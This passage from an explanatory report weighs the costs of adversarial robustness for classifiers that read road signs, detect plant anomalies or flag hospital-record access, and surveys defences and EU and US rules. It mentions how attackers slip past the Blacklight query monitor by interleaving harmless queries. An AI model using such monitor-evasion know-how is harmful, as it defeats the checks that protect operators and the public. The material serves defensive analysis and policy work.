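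Few defences meet that standard. The masking defence for road signs lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.2% to 93.7%. Even if it stopped every attack, it would be worth using only if about 5.5% or more of all signs were altered, assuming that errors on clean and altered signs do equal harm.

This version of the model leaves out the cost of training. Raff and colleagues say robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Their figure may be too high for many models, since training with the ten-step search described earlier takes only about eleven times as much.

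### When an attack costs more than a mistake

Equal costs are a poor assumption where people can get hurt. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude. If a bank approves a loan by mistake, an honest customer may return the money, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. If an error on an attack input costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the tolerable loss becomes

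z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

With k = 100 and the other numbers unchanged, z is 0.95/1.99, or about 48 percentage points, so a robust model would break even at only 47% accuracy. This illustrates how strongly the result depends on k, but car makers should not treat 47% as an acceptable accuracy for reading signs. The table shows the result under other assumptions, each for an ordinary model that is 95% accurate.

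| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack error | Further assumption | Tolerable loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Same as an ordinary error | None | 0.95 |
| 1% | 100 times as high | None | 48 |
| 1% | 100 times as high | Half of attacks also fool the robust model | 32 |
| 1% | 100 times as high | Only 6.67% of attacks fool the ordinary model | 3.2 |
| 1 in a million | 100 times as high | None | 0.01 |

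The third row is realistic for some defences, since the hardened power-grid detector still missed 47% of false data. The fourth row uses the success rate of existing hiding patterns on commercial cars. A car maker that expected attackers to do no better than that would have much less reason to give up accuracy, even if one sign in a hundred were altered.

Attacks on real machines are probably much rarer than that. At one attack per million inputs, giving up five percentage points of accuracy makes sense only if an attack error does about 56,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That ratio is possible for a car, where an ordinary error may be a misread speed limit that the driver ignores and an attack could cause a fatal crash. It is very unlikely for a classifier that only sorts photographs.

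The model has other weaknesses in safety-critical use. It weights every ordinary error equally, although a false alarm at a water plant and a missed overflow have very different consequences. It holds p fixed, whereas attackers may choose targets with weak defences. It was also designed for a company's decision, and a company that counts only its own losses will leave out some of the harm to pedestrians or to people who drink the water.

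Applying the rule requires an estimate of p. Raff and colleagues recommend that companies check a random sample of predictions by hand, which gives an upper bound on p. If 3,000 checked predictions include no attacks, p is below 0.1% with about 95% confidence. With k = 100, the tolerable loss is then at most 8.6 percentage points. But the check finds only attacks that the checker recognises. If a plant has never had an intruder, its clean record also gives little indication of what the first one will do.

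Raff and colleagues still recommend robustness for governments and their suppliers, for organisations where a successful attack would bring a large reward, and for companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They also expect that as ordinary security improves, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

### The dispute over realistic attackers

The cost argument depends on attacks being rare or difficult, and some researchers think the literature makes them look too easy. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), Kevin Eykholt, who led the stop-sign trials, and Ahmed and colleagues argue that attack papers routinely give the attacker free access to the model and the defender no chance to respond, while proposed defences must withstand every attack a reviewer can imagine. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defences in the 2023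 programmes of two leading security conferences.

Their main example is a published attack on a system that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, makes extra requests to disguise the one that matters. These extra requests escaped detection every time when the attacker had the whole access log, but only 25% of the time when the attacker had part of it. Even 30% of an average week's log is about 24,700 requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140. To get the access that the paper assumes, an attacker would probably need help from the hospital's IT staff, who could bypass the detector anyway.

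This criticism applies less to an industrial plant, where an intruder can record sensor traffic instead of guessing it. But it is still a large assumption that an attacker can get in.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues also tested how easily an attacker's preparations can be detected. Without monitoring, all 100 attacks on an adversarially trained image classifier eventually succeeded. When the query monitor Blacklight could stop the attacker, 7 of 100 white-box attacks and 13 of 100 black-box attacks succeeded. However, the monitor stored only the last 50 queries, and attackers who sent enough harmless queries between their attack queries nearly always succeeded. The white-box figure is also of limited use because someone with a full copy of the model could prepare the attack offline.

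Experience with deployed products supports looking beyond the model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on a security review with full access to machine-learning systems used by millions of people. The reviewers often found the weakness in the program logic that combined several models' outputs, and making each model more accurate did not remove it. Attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the software. Evtimov and colleagues do not find this reassuring, because they think crude attacks are currently more likely than calculated ones and just as hard to stop. The paper gives no success rates and does not name the systems, so these are expert observations rather than measurements.

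### One weakness in every unit

Even an attack that is difficult to develop can matter, because it can be reused on every copy of a classifier. A hospital's detector may exist in one place, but a car maker sells the same classifier hundreds of thousands of times. Suppose finding a pattern that works costs $500,000. No criminal would spend that to stop one car worth $50,000, but spread over 500,000 identical cars, the cost is $1 each. The inventor can also sell or publish the pattern, and later users need none of the original skill.

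Raff and colleagues accept part of this. In the documented cases they reviewed, robust methods appeared most useful when data had been stolen or when users received the model and could take it apart. For example, anyone could obtain a copy of the antivirus product Cylance, and researchers used what they found inside it to make malicious files look harmless. Robust learning was one of the few workable remedies.

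The physical evidence is mixed. The printed umbrella worked on drones from two manufacturers, so a weakness can extend beyond one product, but the patterns that hid a stop sign from one commercial car did not fool another. Neither study tested many units of the same model, but units with identical software and cameras should usually respond similarly.

A weakness shared by many units can also make them fail at the same time. The break-even formula gives 1,000 errors the same expected cost whether they are spread over ten years or happen in one morning, but emergency services could cope far better if they were spread out. A manufacturer can in principle repair every unit at once, but Evtimov and colleagues found that replacing a model was slow because other software often relied on its outputs following a particular distribution. They recommend leaving the classifier unchanged and putting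 separate checks in front of it, because engineers can update those faster.

Plants are less uniform than cars because each anomaly detector learns from a single plant's sensors, but that may change. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, reports that vendors increasingly build AI into industrial devices. If many plants install the same device with the same pre-trained model, they will share its weaknesses.

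### Safety around the classifier

Engineers can also design the system so that a fooled classifier does little harm. The strongest safeguard is an independent safety interlock, a simple device that prevents a dangerous state whatever the rest of the system does. In a water tank, a float switch near the top can cut power to the inlet pump directly. An intruder who falsifies the level reading and evades the anomaly detector would still have to defeat the switch to overfill the tank.

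This protection depends on the interlock failing independently of the detector. If evasion succeeds 30% of the time and the switch fails once in 1,000 demands, both defenses fail in 0.03% of attempts. If the interlock takes its reading from the same network as the detector, one set of false values can defeat both, and the figure returns to 30%. An interlock also covers only the hazards its designers foresaw. For example, a float switch won't detect a wrong dose of chlorine. An attacker who can trigger the switch can also stop the pump at will.

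Human confirmation suits decisions that are rare and slow. A driver could approve a jump in cruising speed, but has no time to confirm anything 15 metres from a hidden stop sign. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, and warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices. Confirmation adds little if the person sees the same false readings that the model receives. The agencies therefore suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses. They also warn that people who rely on AI can lose the skills to run the equipment by hand.

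A car can check fixed signs against map data. If the map shows a stop sign, the car can slow down even when a sticker hides the sign from the camera. For speed limits, the car could follow the lower of the map and camera readings. If the camera reads an altered 35 sign as 85 and the map gives 35, the car stays at 35, and it still follows a temporary 20 limit at roadworks. However, an outdated map or a false sign with a low number would slow the car unnecessarily. This policy is also hard to reconcile with the European principle that a real sign takes precedence.

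A designer can also limit what the model can do. A sign reader might only warn the driver, or might lower the car's speed but never raise it. In a plant, CISA and its partners prefer designs that send data out to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back into the control network. They also recommend setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Such limits also reduce the benefit of AI. A self-driving car cannot steer without perception, so the limits are easiest to apply to advisory systems, even though those need protection least.

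### Binding duties and official advice

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, makers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control evasion attacks, which use adversarial examples. A maker may therefore be able to comply partly by detecting attacks and limiting their effects. The article sets no minimum accuracy under attack. A non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that solutions should fit the system's risks and context.

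That flexibility makes the duty hard to verify. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), identify shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the technical standards and benchmarks that would specify what they require. The standards are late, which is one reason the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 15 is not yet binding as of December 2026.

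| High-risk system | How Article 15 applies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in water or electricity supply | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a medical device | Directly, unless device law protects people equally well | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in industrial machinery | Through amended machinery rules | By 2 August 2028 |
| AI in a car | Only through vehicle rules | No date in the Act |

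The last two rows reflect a division in the Act's list of product laws. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section B, which include those for motor vehicles and now machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. For medical devices, it must specify by August 2027 where existing law already protects people well enough to replace parts of the Act.

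A plant's anomaly detector may fall outside the duty. The European Union now defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Software meant solely to improve performance has no safety function. The original Act's recitals also exclude components used only for cybersecurity, which could describe a detector sold purely to catch intruders. The same model might be covered if its maker sold it to prevent overflows.

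If a maker lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This exemption gives makers a reason to keep an old classifier even when a redesign would make it more resistant to attack. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

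The main binding cybersecurity regulation for cars is UN Regulation 155. In countries that apply it, a manufacturer must have an approved system for managing cyber risks before it can get a new type of vehicle approved. The regulation requires manufacturers to manage risk across the vehicle, but it does not prescribe a robust classifier. The European speed-assistance rules are also binding, but their test uses undamaged signs, so a car can pass without any resistance to altered ones.

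In the United States, the law requires makers of connected medical devices to give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for handling cybersecurity vulnerabilities. The agency's more detailed guidance is voluntary, and manufacturers may satisfy the law in other ways. NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, is also voluntary. It provides common terms for attacks and defences, which regulators and manufacturers can use in their own requirements.

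Nine agencies in seven countries, including CISA, wrote the joint guidance on operational technology, meaning systems that control physical equipment, and state that following it is voluntary. They advise operators to include adversarial inputs in their threat models, consult MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and have testers attack the AI system regularly. They also advise logging the system's inputs and outputs, which would help an investigator recognise an evasion afterwards. The agencies recommend contracts that let the operator switch AI features off and ask vendors to disclose signs that their AI can take inappropriate action. The guidance includes no test for resistance to evasion and sets no level that a detector should reach. It is unusually firm that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.
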